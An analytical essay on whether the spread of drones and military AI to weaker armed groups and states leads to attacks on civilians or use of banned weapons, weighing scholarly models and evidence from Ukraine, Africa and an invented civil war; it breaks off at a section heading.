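# Does the Spread of Military AI to Weaker Belligerents Encourage Unconventional Escalation?

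## What does the argument say, and about which side?

Military AI is software that performs military tasks, such as recognising targets, guiding weapons, navigating or analysing intelligence, with less human input than they used to need. Scholars of war call its spread from the first users to other states and armed groups "diffusion". Much of the concern about that spread centres on cheap drones, though people still fly most of them.

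One argument that the spread of military AI to weaker belligerents could make wars crueller has three steps. First, the weaker side in a war acquires military AI. Second, the AI cancels the stronger side's conventional advantage, which is the superiority in troops, armour, artillery and aircraft that lets it expect to win ordinary battles. Third, a side that has lost this advantage escalates unconventionally by deliberately attacking civilians, using chemical or biological weapons, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

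"Weaker" and "stronger" refer to conventional strength before the new technology arrived. A rebel army that stops a government's tanks with drones is therefore still the weaker belligerent, even while it is winning.

Taken literally, the argument is about the stronger side, because only that side had an advantage to lose. But much of the worry about AI in war is about rebels and terrorists, and one can also argue that the weaker side will behave better once it can fight soldiers on reasonably equal terms. These claims need different evidence.

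### Who supports which link

No author appears to have published the whole chain. Its links have separate supporters, most of whom were writing about something else.

The arrival of new weapons on the weaker side is the easiest part of the argument to document, at least for drones. In *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025) report that 91 non-state groups had launched a drone attack by 2023, up from six in 2018, while the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40. These figures don't measure the spread of software. Tran argues in *Leveling the Battlefield* that cheap, open-source AI is eroding the advantages of states, but the paper's main figure, 440 cases of armed groups using weaponised drones between 2016 and 2020, doesn't measure software either.

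How much AI the weaker side has depends on who it is. Ukraine has plenty. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a Ukrainian system that scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, and Ukrainian units in which one operator picks a target and a group of drones coordinates the strike. Kempkey and colleagues find that rebels, cartels and terrorists have so far gained human skill in flying and fighting with drones from war zones, rather than AI.

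The second link, that the new weapons narrow the gap between weak and strong, also has support. Brookings (2021), the Washington research institute, warned that AI in the hands of non-state groups threatens to upset the existing balance between them and states. Schwartz and colleagues describe how this might work. Constant surveillance from the air makes it hard to surprise an enemy or to advance, so governments that would once have crushed a rebellion quickly get a stalemate instead. They expect longer and deadlier civil wars, but they do not claim that the frustrated side turns to atrocities. Whether autonomy favours the weak is disputed. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone* finds that the scholars who think it does have not backed the claim with rigorous analysis.

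The main source for the third link, Downes's *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), predates the drone wars. Downes studied interstate wars from 1816 to 2003 and traced attacks on civilians to two causes. One is desperation to win and to save lives on one's own side in long, costly wars of attrition. The other is the wish to conquer and annex territory, which gives an invader a reason to get rid of the people living there.

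Even if drones produce stalemate and wars of attrition breed attacks on civilians, a stalemate has to last and cause heavy losses before it can produce the desperation that Downes describes in *Targeting Civilians in War*. The book comes close to inviting a more direct inference from drones to attacks on civilians. On its account, democracies fighting Iraq in 1991 and 2003 could win without targeting civilians because they beat overmatched enemies quickly, and it is uncertain whether they would show the same restraint against a more powerful opponent. This raises the worry that their restraint would also fail against an otherwise overmatched enemy with good drones. But a government that loses its advantage has not necessarily lost the war, or even suffered heavy losses. If its offensive stalls, it can dig in, negotiate, or buy drones of its own.

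### What counts as unconventional escalation

In this argument, escalation is unconventional because of who the target is or what the weapon is. Soldiers often use "unconventional" for guerrilla warfare, but ambushing a supply convoy, planting a mine under a truck and flying a drone into a tank are irregular attacks on military targets, and the argument doesn't count them as unconventional escalation. A rebel group escalates in this sense if it starts bombing markets, but not if it only changes its tactics from pitched battles to ambushes.

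Attacks on civilians count as unconventional escalation when they amount to civilian victimisation, a wartime strategy that either targets civilians or does not distinguish them from soldiers. The term is Downes's, and it covers more than direct targeting, according to a review published by the Carnegie Council. An attack on a military target that kills bystanders is not victimisation if the attacker was trying to distinguish civilians from soldiers.

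That depends heavily on the attacker's purpose, which is harder to infer from the damage when weapons are precise. Bales and Mutschler, in *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, describe a Russian cruise missile destroying a power substation in the Ukrainian city of Mykolaiv while the apartment blocks around it stay standing. In their view, the real target is the people in those blocks, who lose their heat, light and water, a harm that a count of deaths would almost entirely miss.

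Chemical and biological arms are the main examples of atrocity weapons, whose use is widely treated as criminal in itself. Using gas counts as unconventional escalation even when the targets are soldiers. A nuclear threat also counts, even if nobody carries it out.

Finally, the escalation has to be deliberate. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), which cites RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) among its sources, distinguishes two other kinds. In accidental escalation, a state does something it never intended, through a malfunction, a human error or loose control over its forces. In inadvertent escalation, it acts on purpose but does not know that it is crossing the other side's red line. Military AI could well increase both. An autonomous weapon might, for example, strike a regional headquarters that is also part of the enemy's nuclear command network. The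 danger is serious, although truly inadvertent wars are rare, according to the MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents*. But the three-link argument is about a choice that commanders make knowingly, so neither kind is evidence for it.

### Desperation, opportunity and substitution

An invented war helps show why the same weapons could either encourage or discourage unconventional escalation. The government of Varda has tanks, artillery and aircraft. The rebel Hill Front has rifles and controls a mining province. For two years the army takes any town it wants, and the rebels, who cannot stop a tank, bomb cafés in the capital. Then a foreign patron sends the rebels several thousand first-person-view (FPV) drones, small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, usually straight into the target. If jamming cuts the pilot's signal, onboard software keeps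 the drone on course for the last few seconds. The drones begin to destroy army vehicles on the roads.

Under the desperation mechanism, a side attacks civilians or uses banned weapons because it expects conventional means to bring defeat or unacceptable losses. Varda's generals can no longer reach the rebels, so they shell the towns that feed the rebels or drop chlorine on trenches their infantry has failed to take.

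Under the opportunity mechanism, a side harms civilians because it has the means and expects little punishment, whether or not it is losing. The Hill Front is doing well, has drones to spare and does not fear prosecution, so it flies some of the drones into buses carrying people from a community that supports the government.

The substitution mechanism works in the opposite direction, because a side that gains an effective weapon against soldiers has less need to attack civilians. The Hill Front, for example, stops bombing cafés because destroying tanks does more for its cause and loses it less sympathy abroad.

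These mechanisms differ in whether AI changes a belligerent's incentives or its capabilities. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) treats the two separately, arguing that AI may make conflict worse by enabling more lethal weapons and may also change incentives so that conflict is more likely to break out or escalate. The desperation mechanism is a claim about incentives, because Varda's army already had artillery and the drones changed its reason to fire at towns. The rebels in the bus attack gained a new capability, though they may have wanted to do something like it for years.

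Kempkey and colleagues make the same distinction in a formula for the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, which multiplies the rate of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the severity of a success. Skills and weapons that leak out of war zones should raise the chance of success but are unlikely to raise the rate of attempts, because such a transfer "improves execution, not underlying motivation". If that is right, we can infer rather little about how often armed groups will choose to kill civilians from evidence that they are getting better drones.

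Capability and incentive can also work in opposite directions within one army. Chae (2025), in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts*, calls military capacity a double-edged sword. A capable army has less to gain in the short term from killing civilians, but it has deadlier means of doing so if its government wants them dead. Chae argues that which effect prevails depends on how politically damaging the killing would be.

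A new capability can also create an incentive by itself. In *One-Sided Violence in Two-Sided Wars*, Zhukov (2026) asks why one side in a war so often keeps punishing civilians while its rival holds back. He argues that violence is effective when a force can identify the people who help its enemy and spare their neighbours, because civilians can then make themselves safer by switching sides. A force that draws its recruits or money from elsewhere can punish civilians indiscriminately because it can withstand their hostility. Either condition can hold for a side that isn't losing. A tool that makes targeting more precise could therefore give a confident belligerent a new reason to coerce civilians, which would make the pattern of violence a less reliable sign of desperation.

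### Four versions of the argument

With the mechanisms in hand, the claim that the spread of military AI encourages escalation splits into four.

The argument as first stated is about strong-side desperation, in which the stronger belligerent loses its advantage and attacks civilians or resorts to banned weapons, as Varda's army does. This version is supported by combining Schwartz and colleagues on stalemate with Downes on attrition. But strong armies have long done such things while their advantage was intact. As Chae notes, Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) treats "barbarism" as a strategy the relatively strong use to break a weaker insurgent's will. An atrocity by the stronger side after drones arrive may therefore be part of a strategy it would have followed anyway.

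Most writing on terrorism and AI concerns the weak-side opportunity version of the argument. War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* warns that AI could let non-state groups automate killing on a massive scale. The legal study *Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups* (2023) examines how policymakers can keep armed groups from breaking the laws of war with autonomous weapons once these are easy to get. This version does not need the second link, because a drone that can chase a bus is dangerous to civilians whether or not it can stop an armoured column.

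Weak-side substitution predicts less unconventional escalation. It starts from the old idea that terrorism is a "weapon of the weak", which Chae takes from the political scientist Martha Crenshaw. If rebels bomb cafés because they cannot hurt an army, a weapon that lets them hurt it should reduce the bombing.

Weak-side desperation reverses the middle of the chain. The stronger side's AI improves faster, the gap widens, and the weaker side escalates because it no longer has any hope of winning conventionally. In the invented war, Varda buys better jammers and autonomous interceptors, the rebels' drones stop getting through, and the rebels start bombing cafés again.

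The closest thing to a published statement of the full argument covers these last two versions, and only for states with nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues argue that if autonomous systems tilt the conventional balance sharply in one country's favour, a nuclear-armed opponent may threaten or use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. They then allow for the opposite. Commercial firms drive the development of AI and robotics, these technologies have spread quickly, and AI may turn out to be a "net leveler" that lets weaker nuclear powers defend themselves conventionally and lean less on the bomb. (By autonomous systems they mostly mean older, rule-based automation, so machine learning plays a limited part in the argument.)

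The two passages are consistent. Both assume that conventional weakness leads to reliance on nuclear weapons, and the conclusion reverses depending on whether the gap between the belligerents widens or narrows. If the premise also applies to the stronger side, it implies that this side becomes desperate as its advantage shrinks, though Horowitz and colleagues do not take that step. Levelling would then mostly shift desperation from one belligerent to the other, with no general reason to expect the total to rise. The best reply in defence of the argument is that a war of attrition can make both sides desperate at once.

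### What would count as evidence

| Version | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong-side desperation | The stronger side attacks civilians or uses banned weapons more after drones stall its offensives, and most where its losses are heaviest | It did so just as much before the drones came, or does so mainly while advancing |
| Weak-side opportunity | An armed group turns its new weapons on civilians while holding its own against soldiers | It keeps to military targets although civilians are within reach and nobody would punish it |
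| Weak-side substitution | A group's attacks on civilians fall as its attacks on soldiers succeed, and rise again when jamming blunts its drones | Both kinds of attack rise together |
| Weak-side desperation | The weaker side turns to terror or nuclear threats after the stronger side's AI pulls ahead | It settles, or falls back on guerrilla attacks against soldiers |

These tests rely heavily on timing, which can mislead. Long wars tend to give new weapons time to arrive and to make belligerents desperate, so drone use and atrocities could rise together without either causing the other. Wars of annexation are especially easy to misread. An invader that wants the land without its people has a motive to attack civilians from the first day, as Downes found. If drones then stall its offensive, researchers will wrongly attribute the attacks to strong-side desperation. Orders, minutes and intercepted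 conversations that show why commanders escalated would be better evidence than another correlation, but they usually become available only decades later.

None of these tests isolates the effect of AI, either. A rise in attacks after FPV drones arrive is evidence about cheap, precise weapons flown by human pilots. Measuring what the software adds would require comparing forces that fly their drones by hand all the way to the target with similar forces whose drones finish the attack on their own.

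## Does military AI narrow the gap between strong and weak forces?

In most combat drones today, software takes control only late in the flight or not at all. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) finds that the vast majority of unmanned systems in the war in Ukraine are far from autonomous, and that most FPV drones are only as effective as their pilots. Every system still needs at least one human pilot, and many need a crew. A weaker belligerent can therefore acquire many drones but very little AI, and the drones may narrow the gap with little help from software.

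### What the software does

One widespread addition is terminal guidance, software that keeps a drone on course after jamming cuts its pilot's signal. It steers only towards an object that the pilot has already selected through the camera. Many Ukrainian drones can cover several hundred metres this way, according to the American defence analyst Scharre (2026). Other software picks out likely targets in the video, or works out a drone's position without GPS by matching the camera's view to stored satellite images. The last method suits high-flying, long-range drones better than FPVs flying close to the ground.

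AI guidance and targeting are cheap to add to drones. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, supplies guidance modules at $300 per drone, and Kirichenko (2025) reports that AI targeting can cost as little as $25 to add. Steckler cites a 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, though the strikes were still imprecise. Kirichenko gives a smaller rise in accuracy, from 30–50 per cent to about 80. Taking the middle of each range, a unit would need between one and two drones for each one that arrives, instead of nearly seven, on the first set of figures, and a little over one, instead of two and a half, on Kirichenko's. The software would then let the same stock of drones reach between two and five times as many targets, although pilots, targets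 and jamming may also have differed.

People still find the target, choose it and judge whether it is worth hitting. Telling a wrecked vehicle from a working one, or a fighter from a civilian, takes more capable models than small drones can run, and Steckler reports that systems able to do this remain largely confined to simulations and demonstrations. Even the best models for spotting objects perform roughly 30 per cent worse on a drone's small computer than in the laboratory. In January 2026, the head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming, in which drones coordinate with one another, "overstated". Instead of using autonomy to overcome jamming, some units connect the drone to its pilot with a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect and which keeps a human in control throughout.

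Some weapons need less supervision, such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target to crash into. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) reports at least 24 models of these munitions in 16 countries. Israel's Harpy searches for radars on its own, and Russia's Lancet tracks targets with an Nvidia computing module. But governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used the fully autonomous modes in battle.

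American weapons have had target recognition, terminal guidance and backup navigation for decades. Steckler points out that the main change is in scale and cost. Functions that only rich armies could once afford now fit on a drone that costs less than $1,000, which is the best reason to expect the gap between strong and weak forces to narrow somewhat.

### How far drones have spread

Worldwide, 40 states were using drones in 2023 and 91 armed groups had attacked with them, but these totals give equal weight to a militia with one quadcopter and an army with a million. Later evidence is regional and points to further spread. The Egmont Institute (2026), a Belgian think tank, reports 484 drone strikes in thirteen African countries in 2024. In February 2025 JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, used FPV drones to drop explosives packed in plastic bottles on army positions in Burkina Faso.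 Ukrainian specialists are training rebels in northern Mali to use drones controlled through fibre-optic cables.

There are early signs that these groups are using AI. According to a February 2026 UN report cited by the Egmont Institute, Islamic State's West African branch has been stockpiling drone parts and has used offline AI tools to help its drones evade detection and jamming. This qualifies but does not overturn Kempkey and colleagues' finding that it is human skill that has spread from the war zones so far.

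Stronger forces have also been acquiring drones. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger all have Turkish TB2s, and in Sudan foreign patrons supply both the army and the rebel Rapid Support Forces. Among the largest users, Ukraine makes about four million drones a year by Scharre's figures, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000, but Ukraine is fighting Russia, which also makes millions. The first link of the argument is therefore sound for drones but weak for AI, and both technologies are spreading to stronger forces as well as weaker ones.

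### Helping the defender and helping the weak

Scholars often judge new weapons by the offence-defence balance, which is how easy existing technology makes it to attack and take ground compared with holding it. Robert Jervis set out an influential version in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Garfinkel and Dafoe explain in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that Jervis distinguished how much an attacker's spending achieves against a defender's from how much a side gains by moving first. When attacking is easy, states have more to fear from each other and more reason to strike early. Van Evera concluded in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) that war is far more likely when conquest is easy.

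In 1995, Sean Lynn-Jones expressed the offense-defense balance as a ratio of spending. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann used a similar ratio in 1998 and treated the advantage of striking first as a separate matter.

The theory has critics. James Fearon suggested in 1997 that easy conquest makes the results of war less predictable, which could deter cautious leaders from starting one. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do worst when attackers have a middling advantage, because they must pay for large armies and still fight large wars. Stephen Biddle's objection matters more here. He argued in *Military Power* (2004) that armies which disperse, take cover and use combined arms well are much less vulnerable even to modern weapons, so skill explains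 victory better than the technology of the day.

The offence-defence balance compares attacking with defending, and either belligerent may have to do both, so a technology can favour defenders without favouring the weaker side.

In the invented war, suppose Varda outspends the Hill Front five to one and the balance is 3:1, so Varda can take towns. Drones then push the balance to 6:1 and Varda's offensives fail, which is a gain for the rebels. But the Hill Front, which already needed fifteen times its own budget to march on the capital, now needs thirty times. If Varda had outspent the rebels ten to one, it could still take towns, but at greater expense. A shift towards defence therefore helps a weaker belligerent that has ground to hold and an enemy who is not too much stronger. It does little for guerrillas who hold no ground, and it hurts rebels who must eventually attack to win.

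Drones do not always favour the defender either. Schwartz and colleagues generally expect them to produce stalemates, but make an exception for wars in which one side lacks drones, air defences or good defensive tactics. Their example is the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan used Turkish drones to destroy $1 billion worth of Armenian equipment.

### Why the balance can change direction

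Garfinkel and Dafoe found another problem with Lynn-Jones's definition. It implies that if $3 million of attacking forces is just enough to beat $1 million of defence, then $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million. They show that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, because attackers exploit gaps and a defender who spends enough can close them.

Their model of an invasion has a front with, in one worked case, ten points where the attack might come. To break through at a point, the attacker needs twice the defender's force there, and no more than one unit of force can usefully crowd into it. The defender does not know where the blow will fall and spreads its troops evenly. The attacker packs as many points as it can. If each side has *x* units, the attacker fills *x* points, meets *x*/10 of a unit at each and loses twice that amount. For whole numbers up to five, the force that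 gets through is therefore

*x* × (1 − 2*x*/10).

With one unit on each side, 0.8 of a unit breaks through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 units break through; with four, 0.8 does; and with five, none does. The attacker therefore gains when both armies double from one unit to two, but loses that gain when they double again.

With missiles, however, more spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target, ten missiles against ten interceptors leave two that get through on average, and a thousand against a thousand leave two hundred. Interceptors would get in each other's way before there were enough of them to block every missile. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so they might eventually fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far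 from certain.

AI is mainly a multiplier in this model, since software costs little to copy and could let a few people direct many drones. Larger swarms would help attackers first and might help defenders later, so a weak force that raids bases would benefit, at least for a while. But in the model both sides grow together, whereas in a civil war the government may be able to afford saturation when the rebels cannot.

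### The case that cheap autonomy helps the weaker side

The strategist T.X. Hammes, the political scientist Sarah Kreps and Scharre have argued that autonomous weapons will tend to favour poorer forces, including insurgents. Georgetown Security Studies Review summarises their reasons. Software can recognise a government's tanks, power stations and ministries more easily than it can recognise a fighter in ordinary clothes. Insurgents may also accept errors that a democracy would not. Swarms could overwhelm small numbers of excellent weapons, and cheaper destructive power most benefits forces that could not afford expensive weapons.

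*Losing the War of the Future* (Scharre, Foreign Affairs, 2026) takes its recent evidence from the US war with Iran from February to April 2026. American forces dominated the skies and carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft and kept control of the Strait of Hormuz. The United States used up roughly half of its Patriot missiles. A Patriot costs about $4 million, while the Iranian Shahed attack drones it may have to shoot down cost an estimated $7,000 to $50,000 each.

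This shows that a much weaker state can do serious harm to a stronger one and deny it its aims. It is poor evidence that AI narrows the gap, because the AI that Scharre describes in that war was American. Language models helped to rank targets and assemble strike packages. Iran also did not remove the conventional advantage in the sense that the three-link argument requires. It made American air superiority less useful but could not stop the bombing.

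### Surveillance, supplies and countermeasures

The Georgetown article doubts that low cost alone lets military AI narrow the gap. A new weapon helps weaker forces disproportionately under particular conditions, such as when it counters something only stronger forces have, as Stinger missiles did with helicopters, or when the first few units add far more than the next hundred. It is unclear whether autonomous drones meet the second condition, because twenty of them in a firefight may well be at least ten times as useful as one.

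Surveillance probably favours governments. Surveillance drones can make mistakes that would be intolerable in drones that kill, so this use of AI can mature earlier. Insurgents depend on hiding, whereas governments work from known buildings and lose little by being watched. Governments are also better placed to store and analyse the video. American targeting gives an idea of the speed such resources allow. According to an official cited by Steckler, computer vision raised the number of targets processed from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. Steckler adds that this speed has not brought strategic success in Iran.

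Supplies are a second constraint. Hammes expects insurgents to make what they need with 3D printers, and there is some evidence for this. Schwartz and colleagues describe a rebel engineer in Myanmar who can build drones in a cave from printed parts and pieces of Chinese commercial models. But a workshop like that falls far short of producing thousands of jam-resistant drones a day. Good software also needs data from combat. Kirichenko reports that Ukraine's OCHI system has collected two million hours of footage from more than 15,000 drone crews, and that poorly trained build-your-own targeting kits flooded the Ukrainian front in 2024 and quickly failed. Rebels could copy a finished model more easily than build one, but they would struggle to update it as the enemy changed its camouflage and jamming.

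Cheap weapons have fallen short of expectations before because opponents developed countermeasures. In the late nineteenth century the French *Jeune École*, a school of naval thinkers, expected small, fast torpedo boats to make Britain's large warships too vulnerable to use. Navies responded with nets, quick-firing guns and the destroyer, a new type of small, fast ship used against torpedo boats. The Georgetown article concedes that the defence does not always catch up, and assault rifles and roadside bombs did help poorer fighters.

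A counter to drones, similar to the destroyer, is already appearing. Scharre puts the cost of Merops interceptor drones, which use AI, at around $15,000 each. If defenders can make enough of them, they can shoot down $35,000 Shaheds without relying on Patriot missiles, which cost far more than the drones they destroy. Other defences include jamming, lasers, guns, nets and smoke, and the Georgetown article suggests that the best defences against swarms may be large, conspicuous machines that insurgents cannot field.

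Deception is the one countermeasure to military AI that poor forces can afford as easily as rich ones. US Marines got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Russian and Ukrainian troops use inflatable and plywood decoys, and China reportedly trains soldiers to corrupt the data that enemy AI depends on.

### Quantity and concealment

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND study published in January 2026, examines the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and cyber defence. It advises the American military to use AI for mass, deception, delegated command and cyber resilience.

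The study's argument about quantity relies on Lanchester's square law, an old model of attrition in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. In an example from ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, 300 aircraft, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and lose to 950 simpler aircraft with a strength of 950², or 902,500. The study estimates that a robotic fighter costs a fifth to a quarter as much as a crewed Chinese J-20, so the larger force could also cost less.

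This helps a weaker state that can mass-produce drones against an enemy devoted to expensive ones. But under the square law, if both sides fly the same cheap drone and one has twice as many, that side has four times the strength, and in the model it wipes out the other while keeping about 87 per cent of its own force. AI would then narrow the gap only until the richer side switched to cheap drones. Few rebel groups could compete in such a contest.

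The findings on concealment are more favourable to weaker forces. AI can coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage, and combining data from many sensors is a kind of problem that no known method is guaranteed to solve quickly. The RAND team therefore expects the fog of war to persist and perhaps get worse. This is in tension with the Georgetown article's view that surveillance will favour governments. Which side benefits may depend on terrain, since a few fighters in a city have more to hide behind than a column of trucks in a desert.

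The other two competitions affect the gap less directly. The study predicts that headquarters will keep setting goals and local units will keep choosing how to meet them, because each knows things the other does not. In cyberspace, AI that writes code with fewer flaws could shift the advantage to defenders, which would make cyberattacks, one of the cheaper weapons available to a weaker state, less effective.

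### What earlier drone wars showed

Much of the scepticism that military AI narrows the gap comes from wars fought before FPV drones were common. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) examined Libya in 2019–2020, Syria from 2011 to 2021 and Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, and concluded that drones had not revolutionised war. They applied Biddle's argument about skill to the air, where each side tries to find the enemy while hiding from him. Drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and needed expensive supporting equipment and trained people, so they were unlikely to favour attackers or cancel existing inequalities. *Drone warfare*, Defence Industry Europe's summary of the research, says more bluntly that drones worked only for skilled, well-equipped forces facing much weaker enemies.

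Calcara and colleagues studied aircraft weighing more than 600 kilograms, and their conclusion about the cost of entry is now out of date, because a $500 FPV drone needs no runway or satellite link. Their point about skill holds up better, since much still depends on the pilot. The wider literature is also an unreliable guide because, as *The drone revolution?* notes, most studies of how well drones work concern American interventions.

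Ukraine is now the main evidence that military AI narrows the gap, but it may be an unusual case. The air-power analyst Justin Bronk, writing in Foreign Affairs, notes that neither side controls the air and that both lost much of their armour early. Small infantry units have since had to probe fixed lines through minefields, which are close to ideal conditions for cheap quadcopters. An army that kept its aircraft overhead might suffer far less from the same drones. The second link is therefore most credible for a weaker state that makes its own drones, has a front to defend and can keep the enemy's air force away. The Hill Front has a front to defend but doesn't meet the other two conditions.

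Any narrowing may also be temporary, because strong armies can copy weaker ones. They have been slow so far. The Pentagon's Replicator programme set out in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by then, most of them a munition that costs roughly $100,000. Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* warns that faster-adapting adversaries could leave the United States with shorter and shorter periods of superiority as a campaign goes on. Yet an American company reverse-engineered the Shahed, won a contract in the summer of 2025 and had its version, the LUCAS, in combat less than a year later. Steckler expects a total war with a comparable enemy to lower most of the obstacles to adoption, but not all of them. Substitutes for Chinese parts do not yet exist, and integrating the new systems into an army at scale would remain hard however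 urgent the need. A stronger belligerent whose offensives have stalled may therefore have a conventional remedy, if it can hold out for the year or more it takes.

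## When does a belligerent gain by turning to unconventional means?

New weapons affect the case for escalation only if they change what a belligerent stands to gain or lose by it. A general whose offensive has stalled has no military reason to gas the enemy's trenches if gas would not move the front, or if the harm from reprisals would outweigh the value of the ground gained. Political scientists have modelled such choices for both rebels and governments. Their models do not include drones or AI, but one can add a new weapon to them and see what changes.

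### Conventional or irregular tactics

Bueno de Mesquita (2013), in *Rebel Tactics*, models rebel leaders who can fight conventionally, fight irregularly or give up. Conventional tactics work well only with many fighters, whereas a small group of extremists can carry out ambushes and bombings. The payoffs are:

- conventional tactics: κθ_Cλ
- irregular tactics: κ(θ_Iλ + τ)

λ is the share of the population that has joined the fight, from 0 to 1. κ is the rebels' capacity relative to the government's, including weapons, money, organisation and territory. θ_C and θ_I measure how much conventional and irregular tactics gain from extra supporters. τ is what irregular tactics achieve when the leaders fight with no popular support.

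Bueno de Mesquita makes two assumptions. One is that τ is greater than zero, so leaders without followers do better with irregular tactics. The other is that θ_C is greater than θ_I + τ, so leaders with the whole population behind them do better with conventional ones. Somewhere in between, the two pay the same. Since κ multiplies both payoffs, it cancels out of the comparison, and the rebels fight conventionally once

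λ ≥ τ/(θ_C − θ_I).

Suppose θ_C is 1, θ_I is 0.4 and τ is 0.3. The threshold is then 0.3/0.6, or half the population. Drones could move it either way:

| What the drones improve | θ_C | θ_I | τ | Share needed for conventional war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before they arrive) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 50% |
| What a small group can do alone | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 83% |
| What a large force can do in battle | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 30% |
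| Both | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

Few real rebellions mobilise half a country, so the direction of these changes matters more than their size. A movement with 40 per cent support fights irregularly in the first two cases and conventionally in the third. In the last case, the drones make the rebels more dangerous, but the two improvements' effects on how they prefer to fight cancel out.

Which of these cases applies may depend on how much AI the drones carry. Drones flown by hand need pilots and crews, so a movement with many recruits can get much more out of a large supply of them, which looks like a rise in θ_C. Software that could find and attack targets without a pilot would do more for a group with few recruits, which looks like a rise in τ. Piloted drones could therefore draw rebels towards conventional war, and more autonomous ones could later draw them away from it. This is a guess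 about weapons that armed groups mostly do not have yet, but it fits what Kempkey and colleagues expect of AI in terrorism. They think AI help with planning will probably raise the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed, because it gives someone working alone guidance that used to require an accomplice. The difficulty of physically carrying out an attack would still limit the damage.

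### Why success and failure change tactics

Drones might also raise κ, the rebels' general capacity. This can push the rebels over the threshold without moving it. In the model, each person compares the expected returns from the rebellion, minus a cost of joining, with what they would get by staying out. Greater capacity makes joining more attractive, so λ rises. If the Hill Front's success against tanks increases its support from 40 to 60 per cent, it will cross the original threshold of 50 and switch to conventional war.

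The reverse happens when the government is winning. Defeats persuade people that the rebels are weak, so support falls, and leaders who still want to fight turn to irregular tactics. Bueno de Mesquita reads the 2010 Moscow metro bombings as a sign that Russia's campaign in Chechnya had succeeded. The Irish Republican Army likewise turned to guerrilla attacks and assassinations after losing the civil war of the early 1920s and much of its public support. The model therefore gives some support to both weak-side substitution and weak-side desperation.

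Rebels who fall far enough behind give up, but a rise in τ can prevent this. When nobody will join them, the leaders compare κτ, their capacity multiplied by τ, with the value to them of peace. If peace is worth 0.6 and τ is 0.3, they need a capacity of at least 2 to go on fighting. If drones raise τ to 0.5, a capacity of 1.2 is enough. A weapon that makes small groups more effective can therefore keep a failing rebellion going, and without popular support the rebels will fight by irregular means.

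"Irregular" in the model covers guerrilla attacks on soldiers as well as attacks on civilians, and only attacks on civilians count as unconventional escalation. A rise in τ could therefore mean more attacks on civilians or only more ambushes of soldiers, so these results don't yet establish anything about terror. Bueno de Mesquita lists the choice between civilian and military targets among the matters that other models would have to address.

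### Soldiers or civilians

Rebels have limited people and money, so they should use a new weapon where it adds the most. The Hill Front could always kill people in a market with a car bomb, but it lacked a way to destroy a tank or hit a guarded base. Drones therefore help it far more against tanks and bases than against markets. This is the best theoretical reason to expect substitution, with attacks on military targets replacing attacks on civilians.

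Evidence from Afghanistan is consistent with it. In *Rebel Capacity, Intelligence Gathering, and Combat Tactics*, Sonin and Wright estimated how insurgents fought when they became richer. They combined declassified American records of hundreds of thousands of combat operations with differences in how well local conditions suited opium, an important source of rebel money. Richer insurgents attacked more often, adopted new technology, and staged more complex operations on several targets at once. They also became more effective against government and allied forces, especially at well-defended targets.

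Sonin and Wright explain this with a model in which a government can protect only some of its positions and rebels receive imperfect reports about which ones. The better the reports, the more the rebels concentrate their attacks on weak points. In the data, extra money had the most effect where insurgents were already conducting surveillance. American forces had detected such surveillance in 70 of the country's 398 districts in 2006. Camera drones are a cheap way to get such reports, so they may well have a similar effect.

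But the study measures the effect of opium money, not of drones, and rebels who become better at killing soldiers may not kill fewer civilians, since they can do both. They can use a drone's camera to find an unguarded gate at a school as well as at a barracks.

Attacks on civilians also affect how many supporters the rebels have, which the payoffs above leave out. Most rebel groups depend on some local support, and terrorism may alienate the people who provide it. Polo and González argue in *The Power to Resist* that rebels nevertheless use terrorism to mobilise support, and that this helps explain which groups use it and when. If they are right, a group short of followers would still have a reason to attack civilians after acquiring better anti-tank weapons, unless victories over the army recruited people more effectively than terrorism does.

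### The stronger side's calculation

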